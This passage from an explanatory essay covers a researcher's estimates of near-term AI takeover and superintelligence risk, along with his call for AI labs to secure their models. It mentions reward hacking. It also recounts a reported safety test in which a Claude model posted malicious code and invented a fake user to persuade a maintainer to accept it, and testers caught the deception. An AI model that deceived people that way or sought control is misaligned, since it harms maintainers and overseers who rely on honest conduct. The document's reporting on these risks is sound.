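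By November 2026 Christiano thought there might be very little time for repairs. In a lecture in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AIs would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. That would be a critical failure in Yudkowsky's sense, whether or not it killed everyone.

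In an interview the same month (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His remaining hope was that AIs would solve the problem while rapidly improving one another. These are one expert's judgments, not measured rates.

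Christiano's example of the danger also shows that faults can still be repaired. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how a Claude model in a British government safety test posted malicious code, then invented a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. Testers caught this behavior, and developers could learn from it.

Developers have some control over how many tries they get. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". He wanted the companies to secure their models and research first. Otherwise, he argued, a rival could steal a superintelligence while its makers were still developing it, and the makers would be unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong.
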